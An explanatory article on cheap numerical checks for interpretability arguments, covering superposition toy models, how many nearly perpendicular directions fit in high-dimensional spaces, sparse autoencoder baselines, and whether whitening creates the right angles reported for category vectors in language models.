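# Cheap numerical checks on theoretical arguments in interpretability and alignment

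## What is a numerical sanity check, and why do these arguments need one?

A numerical sanity check is a short calculation that tests whether a theoretical claim gives the right number in a concrete case. It takes between a few minutes and a day. It can refute a general claim but cannot prove one. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, and alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups especially need such checks because they often argue from geometry and probability in spaces of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where nobody can picture the answer.

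Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to analyse by hand. The smallest has to pass two inputs, x₁ and x₂, through a single number and then rebuild both. The paper lists three natural ways of doing this: keep the first input, keep the second, or store the difference between them. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, worked out the network's average error exactly instead of comparing those three candidates, and found a fourth solution, in which the network stores a blend of the two inputs. The arithmetic is easy to redo in the extreme case where both inputs matter equally and both vary evenly between 0 and 1, never switching off:

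- Keep one input and return 0 for the other: the average of x₂² is 1/3.
- Store the blend and return (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both: the average of (x₁ − x₂)²/2 is 1/12.

Storing the difference also has an error of 1/3, so the blend has a quarter of the error of any solution on the original list. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised such a solution could exist without correlated inputs. However, McGrath left out the constant that the full network may add to each output. With it, a network that drops one input can return 1/2 in its place, which lowers that error to 1/12 as well. The fourth solution then ties with the first two in this extreme case.

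### Activations, features and superposition

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one dimension per number. If each list had only two numbers, the points would fit on a sheet of paper, but the lists in OpenAI's GPT-3 have 12,288.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If the model represents grammatical number as a direction, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates will predict whether the subject is plural, and adding a suitable vector to the activation will make "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. Researchers compare two directions by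 their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

Researchers have not settled whether features are directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the claim that some concepts are represented as directions and substantial evidence that others are not.

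In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Levine draws five features in a plane as the spokes of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is the sum of their spokes, and reading off feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72°. It is an example of interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another. Levine calls this interference modest, but it is larger between features that aren't neighbours. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart, and the cosine of 144° is −0.81, so when both are active the reading of feature 1 falls to 0.19, which almost erases it.

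Elhage and colleagues argue that sparsity makes this interference tolerable, because two features seldom collide if each is rarely active. When only one feature is active, negative interference has no effect on the output, because the network's output step replaces negative numbers with zero. Their small networks do arrange five features as a pentagon under these conditions, so superposition occurs in at least some networks. Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

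A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo superposition. It rebuilds each activation as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … of directions d from a long learned list. Standard training penalises both the error of the rebuilt activation and the total size of the coefficients z, so that most of them come out as zero. The pentagon's point for features 1 and 2 has only two coordinates, but an ideal sparse autoencoder would return the five coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for it. Real sparse autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension of the activation.

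Arguments about optimisation also need a measure of how far a system's behaviour has moved, and a common choice is the KL divergence between two probability distributions r and s:

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log( r(z) / s(z) )

Levine explains KL divergence as the average extra surprise of an observer who believes s when the truth is r. It is zero only when r and s are equal, and their order matters. If an observer expects heads 90% of the time but the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.51 using natural logarithms. If the observer expects a fair coin but it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. Trying the extreme case, in which the coin is fair but the observer rules out tails altogether, shows that the divergence can be infinite.

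### What three dimensions get wrong

Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan write in *Foundations of Data Science* that intuition from two or three dimensions can be "surprisingly off the mark" in high dimensions. Two quantities show how far off it can be.

The first is the cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the unit vector along the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

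The second is the share of a ball's volume that lies in the outer 1% of its radius. In d dimensions, volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the inner ball, with 99% of the radius, holds 0.99^d of the volume and the outer shell holds 1 − 0.99^d.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Angle between two random directions, 95% of cases | Volume in the outer 1% of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
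| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° | 63.4% |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 89° to 91° | all but 2 parts in 10⁵⁴ |

Two random directions can make almost any angle in three dimensions, but in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's width they are perpendicular to within about a degree. Suppose someone reports a cosine similarity of 0.1 between two directions in a model and concludes that they are almost unrelated. That is reasonable in 100 dimensions, where 0.1 is one standard deviation from zero for random directions. In 12,288 dimensions it is eleven standard deviations from zero, so chance is no longer a serious explanation, at least if random directions are the right comparison. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this standard deviation for the 384-dimensional space in which it measures angles and gets about 0.05.

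Statisticians have long known informally that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made this precise, and treated the typical angle and the most extreme angle in a collection as separate problems. Among many thousands of directions, the closest pair is much closer than a typical pair. The standard deviation in the table describes only the typical pair. How many directions can fit while every pair stays nearly perpendicular is another question.

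Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use the peeling of an orange to show where a ball's volume lies. Removing a thin peel leaves most of the fruit in three dimensions but almost none in high dimensions, because nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If someone averages a quantity over a high-dimensional ball while picturing a typical point somewhere in the middle, their argument is about a region that holds almost none of the volume. Intuition from three dimensions also fails for cubes. In a cube with sides of length 1, the centre of each face is 0.5 from the middle in any dimension, but each corner is √d/2 away, which is 0.87 in three dimensions and 55 in 12,288. Bandeira and colleagues call such cubes both convex and "pointy", a combination that no drawing can show.

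Theorems do not always correct intuition either, because a true theorem can be very loose. Chebyshev's inequality, which Bandeira and colleagues derive in the same chapter, says that the chance of a quantity lying t or more from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Suppose we want at most one pair in a million to have a cosine of 0.1 or more, in either direction. The inequality guarantees this once the space has 100 million dimensions, so a reader could conclude that language models, which have thousands, are far too small for the effect. But in high dimensions the cosine roughly follows a bell curve, so it lies more than 4.9 standard deviations from its mean only about once in a million cases. The condition is then 4.9/√d ≤ 0.1, which about 2,400 dimensions satisfy. The 100 million dimensions from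 Chebyshev's inequality are sufficient but not necessary, and exceed the number needed by a factor of about 40,000.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Simulate: draw random cases and average over them | A wrong constant, exponent or sign in a claimed average |
| Build a toy model: make a small system with a known right answer | A method that scores well without finding that answer |
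| Integrate explicitly: compute an average, probability or volume from its defining integral or sum | An answer guessed from a typical case when other cases dominate |
| Compare with a known bound | A number that no arrangement could produce |
| Compare with a random baseline: repeat the measurement on random, shuffled or untrained data | A pattern that would turn up without any learning |
| Try the smallest or most extreme case | A hidden assumption, or a possibility that the argument left out |

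McGrath's calculation combined explicit integration with the smallest case. Simulation is usually the least work. If someone writes 1/d instead of 1/√d for the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors, the answer at 12,288 dimensions is wrong by a factor of 111. Simulating ten thousand random pairs would reveal the error within seconds, though it would reveal very little about events rarer than one in ten thousand. The sampling has to be random because a regular grid needs far too many points in high dimensions. Bandeira and colleagues count 100 points for a grid with a spacing of 0.01 along a line of length 1, and 10¹⁰ for the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube.

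*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, defines the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies and reports that these fractions seem to add up to the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. For example, five features arranged in a pentagon occupy 2/5 of a dimension each, for a total of 2. In a comment on the paper, Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, connected the fractions to leverage scores, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra whose sum equals the number of dimensions the vectors span. A feature's fraction can never exceed its leverage score, so the fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and a measured total above that would point to a bug in the code.

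Toy models and random baselines matter most where nobody knows the right answer for the real system, and sparse autoencoders are the clearest example. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They then trained four current designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which looks respectable on its own. Because the true features were known, they could also measure how many of them each design had recovered. Three designs had recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common features, and the fourth had recovered 43%.

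A second experiment in the same paper used real activations, with parts of the autoencoder held at or near random values and the rest trained. These partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. Each training run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which is little compute by the field's standards. The results undermine the scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found real features. However, one of the three versions let the directions move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.8²) with any target perpendicular to its start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the chance average of zero. This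 version can therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the tests than those of a version whose directions cannot move at all.

### Where the arguments appear

Much of this work appears outside journals. In their overview of the field's methods, Barez and colleagues use one colour for formally published work and another for research without peer review. *Toy Models of Superposition* is on the website of Anthropic, an AI company. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, first appeared on the same site in 2024 and became a preprint in 2026. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, posted its follow-up to the toy models on a preprint server and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

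Quality control in such places is uneven, but mistakes are easier to study there than in journals. Forum comments sit beneath the claim they correct, and preprint servers keep earlier versions. Journals usually keep referees' reports private, and readers can't see errors that were fixed before printing. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and printed the comments, with their own replies, at the foot of the page. Several of the commenters had rebuilt the experiments from an early draft without using the original code. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the conditions for superposition look quite different when the network uses a different activation function, the nonlinear step that it applies to each number.

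Another comment there describes a network that researchers had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They could not recover the state of the board from its activations with a linear readout that labelled each square black, white or empty, and this counted as evidence against the idea that features are directions. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, relabelled the occupied squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the linear readout worked.

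Such a record is incomplete. The people who commented on *Toy Models of Superposition* had already discussed the preliminary results with its authors, and an error appears only if somebody redoes the calculation and posts a correction. The record therefore omits errors that nobody rechecked and errors that a colleague caught in a draft.

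## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space?

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. If each pair may deviate slightly from 90°, more directions fit, and superposition depends on how many more. The usual answer, "exponentially many", is correct, but for the same model layer it can mean 10²⁰ directions or hardly any beyond d, depending on the deviation allowed. A well-known demonstration failed because it allowed too small a deviation for its number of dimensions.

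### A demonstration with 10,000 vectors

In a 2024 video on his channel 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson took 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran an optimisation that nudged them towards being perpendicular. When he plotted the angles between all pairs, every angle appeared to lie between 89° and 91°. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of the lesson, withdraws this result. The optimisation had pushed some pairs to dot products near ±1, where the vectors point in almost the same or opposite directions, because the cost function barely penalised such pairs. They went unnoticed at the edges of the plot. The correction adds that 100,000 vectors probably can't be this close to perpendicular in 100 dimensions, and the same conclusion holds for the 10,000 in the demonstration.

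The online notes *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* reproduce the code, in which the loss for each pair is the amount by which its absolute cosine exceeds 0.01. A pair at a cosine of 1 therefore adds 0.99, the same as eleven pairs at a cosine of 0.1. If 100 vectors point along each of the 100 coordinate axes, each vector coincides with 99 others and is perpendicular to the remaining 9,900, and the total loss is about 490,000. Random vectors have a total loss of about 3.5 million, and a good arrangement, with every pair at an absolute cosine of 0.1, would have a loss of 4.5 million. Minimising this loss therefore moves the vectors towards clumps. Luisto (2025) likewise writes in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* that the video's method minimised the average cosine, which gave a good average but strong outliers.

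### The Welch bound

A short calculation proves that a better optimiser could not have made the demonstration work. It uses a d × d table built from N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The entry in row a and column b is the sum, over all N vectors, of each vector's a-th coordinate times its b-th.

- The diagonal of the table holds sums of squared coordinates. Each vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, so the diagonal adds up to N.
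- If d numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/d. The squares of all the entries in the table therefore add up to at least N²/d as well.
- Multiplying out shows that this last total equals the sum of cos² over all N² ordered pairs of vectors. The N pairs of a vector with itself contribute N.

The other N(N − 1) pairs must share at least N²/d − N between them. The largest cosine can't be below the root of the average square, so

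max |cos| ≥ √( (N − d) / (d(N − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions it is 0.0995, so some pair is at least 5.7° away from perpendicular. For 100,000 vectors it is only slightly higher, at 0.09995.

The argument also shows that the plot concealed many pairs outside the 89° to 91° range. It sets a minimum for the average of cos², and pairs within the range contribute almost nothing to that average, so at least 0.96% of the pairs had to lie outside the range. Sanderson and Sun write of "a few pairs", but that is about 480,000 of the 50 million, and each vector is in 96 of them on average. In 100 dimensions, at most 103 vectors can all be 89° to 91° apart, and 10,000 vectors need at least 2,472 dimensions. The Welch bound only rules arrangements out, so it doesn't establish that 2,472 dimensions are enough.

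### What is certain to fit

Bounds in the opposite direction come from constructing a set of vectors. Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* gives each vector d coordinates of ±1/√d, with random signs. If ε is the largest cosine allowed, the chance that a given pair exceeds it is at most exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs above ε is below 1, and some choice of signs must therefore produce none. The post limits only positive cosines, but its estimate has a spare factor of two, which is just enough to cover negative ones.

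Greedy selection, which adds directions one at a time, each nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, guarantees a larger set than drawing vectors at random. Each chosen direction rules out at most a fraction 2exp(−dε²/2) of all directions, so another can be added until the set has at least ½exp(dε²/2) directions. The exponent is twice as large as for random vectors, so the guaranteed number of directions is roughly squared.

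These guarantees understate how many vectors can fit. Morning Coffee's *Testing the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) describes a home simulation of 100,000 random vectors in 12,000 dimensions. The largest dot product was 0.0566, which corresponds to an angle of 86.75°. With ε set to that value, exp(dε²/4) guarantees only about 15,000 vectors.

The two formulas make it possible to test the figures that Sanderson and Sun quote from Nick Yoder, a viewer who had explored the question further. One of his four points is only that the number grows very quickly at 85°. The other three have numbers:

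| Smallest angle and dimensions | Yoder's figure | Random vectors, exp(dε²/4) | Greedy selection, ½exp(dε²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85°, 12,288 | well over 4 × 10¹⁰, likely over 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 85°, 116,000 | well over 10¹⁰⁰, likely over 10¹⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁹⁵ | 10¹⁹¹ |
| 89°, 250,000 | not "interesting" below this | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Yoder's figures for 85° are correct and conservative. The random formula guarantees fewer directions than Yoder gives, but greedy selection guarantees far more. The claim about 89° is more doubtful. Greedy selection guarantees more directions than dimensions in spaces of about 79,000 dimensions or more, and the random formula does so from about 157,000.

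Structured arrangements need far fewer dimensions than random ones. Luisto points out that a vector whose coordinates are all ±1/√d has a cosine of only 1/√d with every coordinate axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, 4,096 such vectors can all be perpendicular to each other. Together with the axes they make 8,192 directions, and no two are closer than 89.1°, since 1/√4096 is 0.0156. Kerdock codes, known in coding theory since the 1970s, extend this to 8.4 million directions with the same largest cosine. The number of directions at least 89° apart can therefore be more than two thousand times the number of dimensions. Random constructions don't achieve this because the typical cosine between their directions is about 1/√d, which is the largest cosine in the structured arrangement.

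A longer article on the subject, whose author had corresponded with Sanderson, was also criticised for neglecting coding theory. In the Hacker News thread that lawrenceyan opened under the title *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, the commenter cgadski noted that the article analysed spherical codes without citing any work on them. cgadski also found its graph of a fitted constant ambiguous. The constant could have come from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions, and the article extrapolated it to 10²⁰⁰ vectors in some 12,000 dimensions.

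### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

*Toy Models of Superposition* cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to support the claim that exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space. The lemma is about compressing data. Any N points can be mapped linearly into d dimensions so that every squared distance between them changes by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, as long as d is greater than 8 ln(N)/δ². This condition doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions. In Luisto's example of 10,000 images with a million pixels each, about 7,000 dimensions are enough for δ = 0.1, and ten million images need only about 13,000.

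We can get nearly perpendicular directions from the lemma by starting with N exactly perpendicular vectors in N dimensions, adding the origin, and compressing. The cosines move away from zero by at most 2δ/(1 − δ), so δ has to be about half the largest cosine we allow. Halving δ greatly reduces the number of directions the lemma guarantees, because δ is squared in an exponent. Luisto calculates a guarantee of 13 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of several small language models, with an allowed cosine of about a third, even though the coordinate axes alone give 768. The same calculation for 85° in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3 yields 17, whereas greedy selection yields 10²⁰. The lemma is so weak here because it has to work for every possible set of points and preserve all their distances. Longest path search notes that the two statements are related but don't obviously translate into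 one another.

The survey's general formula for this guarantee, exp((d/8)(2t/(1 − t))²) − 1, where t is the allowed cosine, contains an error. According to the text below it, when t = 0.1 the guaranteed number of directions first exceeds the number of dimensions at d = 29,748. But for those values the printed formula gives about 10⁸⁰ directions instead of about 30,000. It uses the expression for the cosine in terms of δ where it needs the inverse, δ = t/(2 + t). The corrected formula puts the threshold at about 37,000 dimensions, so Luisto's conclusion that the lemma is no help in 768 dimensions still holds.

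"Exponentially many" describes how the number of directions grows as d increases while ε stays fixed. For a given layer, d is fixed too, so the guaranteed number depends on the size of dε². In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, dε² is 93 at 85° but only 3.7 at 89°. Both formulas are still exponential in d at 89°, but the random formula guarantees only two directions and the greedy one three, which is too few to be useful.

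### What optimisers find

Since exact answers can't be obtained, Luisto also generated sets of up to 8,000 vectors by computer and recorded the largest absolute cosine in each. Luisto used three methods: sampling vectors at random, randomly projecting perpendicular vectors from a higher dimension, and minimising an energy that rises steeply as two vectors approach each other. The two random methods generated twice as many vectors as needed, and Luisto discarded half. The table compares the best results for 8,000 vectors with the Welch bound.

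| Dimensions | Best simulated max abs. cosine | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.246 | 0.088 |
| 512 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| 768 | 0.082 | 0.034 |
| 1,024 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| 2,048 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

None of the results violates the bound, and optimisation helps, since 8,000 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions would have a largest cosine of about 0.17. But the simulated values are two to three times the bound, and we can't tell from the table alone whether the optimiser fell short or the bound is loose. Luisto suggests that agreement between methods could count as weak evidence that a true limit is near. In 1,024 dimensions that inference would be wrong, because the search methods all miss the same highly structured arrangements. One of these, a Kerdock code, gives 524,288 directions with a largest cosine of 0.031, which is 65 times as many vectors as Luisto's largest set with less than half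 the overlap.

Upper limits based on surface area are no better. This method surrounds each direction with a cap on the sphere, makes the caps just small enough not to overlap, and divides the sphere's area by the area of one cap. For exactly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, Luisto finds that this gives a limit of 7 × 10¹¹⁶, while the correct number is 768.

### The capacity of a trained model

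All these formulas need an allowed cosine, and nobody knows how large a cosine a language model can tolerate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to estimate this from the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Guha computed the cosine similarity of every pair of token vectors in dozens of open models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as each model's tolerance ε. The models fell into two groups, one with ε above 0.2, whose vectors were not close to perpendicular, and one with ε below 0.1. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens, is in the second group, with an ε of 0.0645.

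Guha put this value into the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula, as exp(dε²/8), and got 8.4 directions. Refitting the constant to simulated random vectors raised the number to 277. Both numbers are far below 32,000, so Guha concluded that the formula badly underestimates what training achieves, and looked for a replacement. The next experiment optimised between 2,000 and 32,000 artificial vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. Its cost function raised each cosine to a power between 40 and 60, which avoids the fault in Sanderson's because the worst pairs dominate the total. The largest cosines that remained fitted the formula

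k = d · exp(dε²/1.293)

where k is the number of vectors. The average error was 7.9%, against 975% for the old formula with its constant refitted to the same data. A version with three further constants reduced the error to 5.4%, and Guha used it to estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million directions. For most other models in the second group, the estimates range from about 10⁵ to 10¹¹.

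Unlike the old formula, the new one correctly gives ε = 0 when k equals d, since d directions can be exactly perpendicular. The same fact shows that neither 8.4 nor 277 can be a maximum, because the coordinate axes already provide 4,096 perpendicular directions. These numbers seem puzzling only because Guha treats the number of directions that the lemma guarantees will fit as a limit.

Known sets of directions also far exceed the 40 million that Guha calls an upper bound. In 4,096 dimensions, Delsarte–Goethals codes, a family that includes the Kerdock codes, contain 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) directions with no absolute cosine above 0.0625. That is almost a million times Guha's estimate, with slightly less overlap than Guha allows. The formula describes what one optimiser achieved with up to 32,000 vectors, and the estimate extrapolates this more than a thousandfold. Guha's two fits both match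 the tested range well, but the one with a single constant gives 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B instead of 40 million.

Another problem is that the formula was fitted to the largest cosine in each set, while the ε measured in the models is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. If the cosines follow a bell curve, 2.3% of all pairs lie above that value, which is about 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens. The token vectors therefore don't form a set whose cosines all stay below Llama 2 7B's ε of 0.0645, and they aren't evidence that training packs vectors more tightly than chance. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an ε of 0.031, half as large, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Because ε measured this way doesn't depend on the number of vectors, it can't limit how many fit in the space.

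Guha warns that the absolute capacities are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. In one such comparison, wider models tend to keep their vectors closer to perpendicular. But random vectors also get closer to perpendicular as width grows, because their ε is 2/√d. In the three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 dimensions, ε is 0.055, 0.044 and 0.048, which is 1.8, 2.0 and 3.1 times the value for random vectors. Relative to chance, the widest model has the least perpendicular embeddings.

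### How many features are active at once

Even a correct count of directions would not be enough to determine how many features a layer can store, because interference adds up. If the directions are 85° apart, each active feature can shift the reading of another by up to 0.087. Twelve active features can shift it by up to 1.05, which is more than the reading of 1 that marks a feature as present.

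The typical case is much milder, and we can estimate it for random directions. Suppose K features are active with strength 1 in d dimensions, and we read off a feature that is inactive. The reading should be 0, but interference gives it a standard deviation of √(K/d). Count the reading as false if it exceeds ½. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the chance of a false reading is then:

- with 10 active features, less than 1 in 10⁶⁸;
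- with 100 active features, about 1 in 70 million;
- with 1,000 active features, about 1 in 25.

With 100 features active at a time, the layer could store about 70 million features before an average input produced one false reading. With 1,000 active, a layer that stored only 100,000 features would produce about 4,000 false readings per input. These estimates cover only storing features and reading them back. Computing with the features introduces more errors.

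## When is a geometric pattern in a model more than chance?

A geometric pattern is evidence that a model has learned something only if the pattern would be weaker in a model that hadn't learned it. Right angles are especially poor evidence, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

### Categories as shapes

The last step of a language model uses one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each candidate for the next token by the dot product of that token's vector with a vector for the text so far. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, has 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, computed a vector for each category of words, such as "animal", from the vectors of the words in it. The result is close to their average.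 The paper makes two claims about these category vectors:

- Categories on the same level, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. In the simplest case this is a simplex: a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions.
- Hierarchy appears as a right angle. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a component perpendicular to it, so "animal" is perpendicular to the difference "mammal" − "animal".

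The second claim rests on the idea that making the model more likely to mention an animal should not favour mammals over birds. Park and colleagues tested the claim on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on inputs that should not have produced these shapes. They tried emotion words grouped under joy, sadness, anger and so on, and five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each (such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"). They also kept the animal categories but replaced the model's token vectors with an untrained random matrix. The plots showed the same right angles and simplices.

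### What whitening does

Park and colleagues rescale the token vectors before measuring any angle. If γ(y) is the original vector of token y, the rescaled vector is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening subtracts the average vector, finds the perpendicular axes along which the cloud of vectors varies, and divides each coordinate along those axes by its standard deviation. The resulting cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction.

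A small example shows how whitening creates right angles. The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) spread ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. The first two are only 11° apart because they share a large first coordinate. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so these two points become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

The same thing happens in 2,048 dimensions, and the table from the proof of the Welch bound shows how strong the effect is. When the variance is equal in every direction, the table's diagonal entries are all equal and its other entries are all zero, which makes the sum of the squared entries as small as possible. If the whitened vectors are also about equally long, their average squared cosine is therefore at its minimum, just under 1/d. The typical cosine in Gemma-2B is then 0.022, the same as for random directions, whatever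 the model has learned.

But whitening only sets an average over 33 billion pairs. "Dog" and "cat" can still be close together, because pairs of related words are a tiny share of the total.

When Park and colleagues left out the whitening, the right angles between levels of the hierarchy disappeared. They count this in favour of whitening, since their theory requires a scale on which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues conclude instead that whitening creates the right angles. The calculation above supports Golechha and colleagues for typical pairs of tokens, but the claim about hierarchy concerns a category and the difference between two categories, so it needs a further step.

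### Why nested categories give right angles

Golechha and colleagues supply that step with an example, a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a space with at least six dimensions. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and make *a* the only member of a subcategory, "lant". These categories are meaningless, but if whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular, all the predicted right angles hold.

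The example contains a small error. Subtracting the average leaves the six vectors in five dimensions, where whitening puts them 102° apart instead of 90°. The conclusion still holds. If the vectors are scaled so that each has a squared length of 5, the dot product of any two is −1. The average of a, b and c then has a squared length of 1, and its dot product with a is also 1, so "blegg" is perpendicular to "lant" − "blegg", as predicted.

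Park and colleagues give the general reason in an appendix to their revised paper. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular to each other and each has squared length L. The average of the m words in a parent category then has squared length L/m. Its dot product with the average of any subset of those words is also L/m, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the parent average. This holds for any parent category whose word list includes the child's words.

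### Why a few points always form a simplex

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any k points, up to 2,049, form a simplex unless they lie in a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, which random points practically never do. A fifth category placed at random also won't fall inside the tetrahedron formed by the other four, because that tetrahedron is three-dimensional and has no volume in the full space.

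In the plots, the words of each category gather around their own corner, but this also happens with random categories. Suppose we average the whitened vectors of 100 random tokens and project the whole vocabulary onto the result, scaled so that the average itself is at 1. The 100 tokens land around 1 and all the others around 0, with a standard deviation of √(100/2048) = 0.22 in both groups. The two groups are 4.5 standard deviations apart only because those 100 tokens determined the axis. A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised the same objection to the original plot of mammals and animals.

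### The reply, and what its baselines establish

One of the original authors replied on the forum where the critique had appeared, first disputing the plot of emotions. The plot used the directions for sadness and for emotions in general, but the critics had never estimated a direction for joy. With directions estimated from the critics' own word lists, sadness has a cosine of 0.22 with joy (an angle of 77°) and 0.68 with sadness − joy. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.22 would be ten standard deviations from zero, so chance does not explain it. However, the cosine is positive, and the critics had expected a negative one for opposites. The authors argued by email that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two directions need not be opposite. The critics still worry about what this means for steering a model away from one emotion and towards another.

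The reply also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between parent and child − parent is then far from zero, as near-perpendicularity predicts. If child and parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The baseline therefore refutes the simplest version of the criticism, that the result is near zero because everything in the space is nearly perpendicular. It doesn't test the argument from nested categories, because a random parent doesn't contain the child's words.

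The shuffled baseline assigns token vectors to words at random, which removes all meaning but keeps each word list nested inside its parent's list. The right angles remained, so nesting alone can produce them.

Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category, so that the child's word list was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines were still near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, and Park and colleagues note that a cosine of −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions.

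We can predict that number. With separate draws, only 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample, so for pure noise the dot product of child and parent is 70% of the parent's squared length. The cosine is then −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent, and −0.16 if it has a quarter. This doesn't happen with real categories, because words for animals, for example, share a component that shows up in any large sample of them.

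The test therefore shows that categories have a common component, which is weaker than the claim about hierarchy. Suppose that the vectors for birds, b, and for furniture, f, are perpendicular and equally long. A meaningless parent category made of equal numbers of birds and furniture has the vector (b + f)/2. Its dot product with b − (b + f)/2 is (|b|² − |f|²)/4, which is zero because b and f are equally long. "Birds or furniture" would therefore pass the test as well as "animal" does, and neither baseline includes such a parent.

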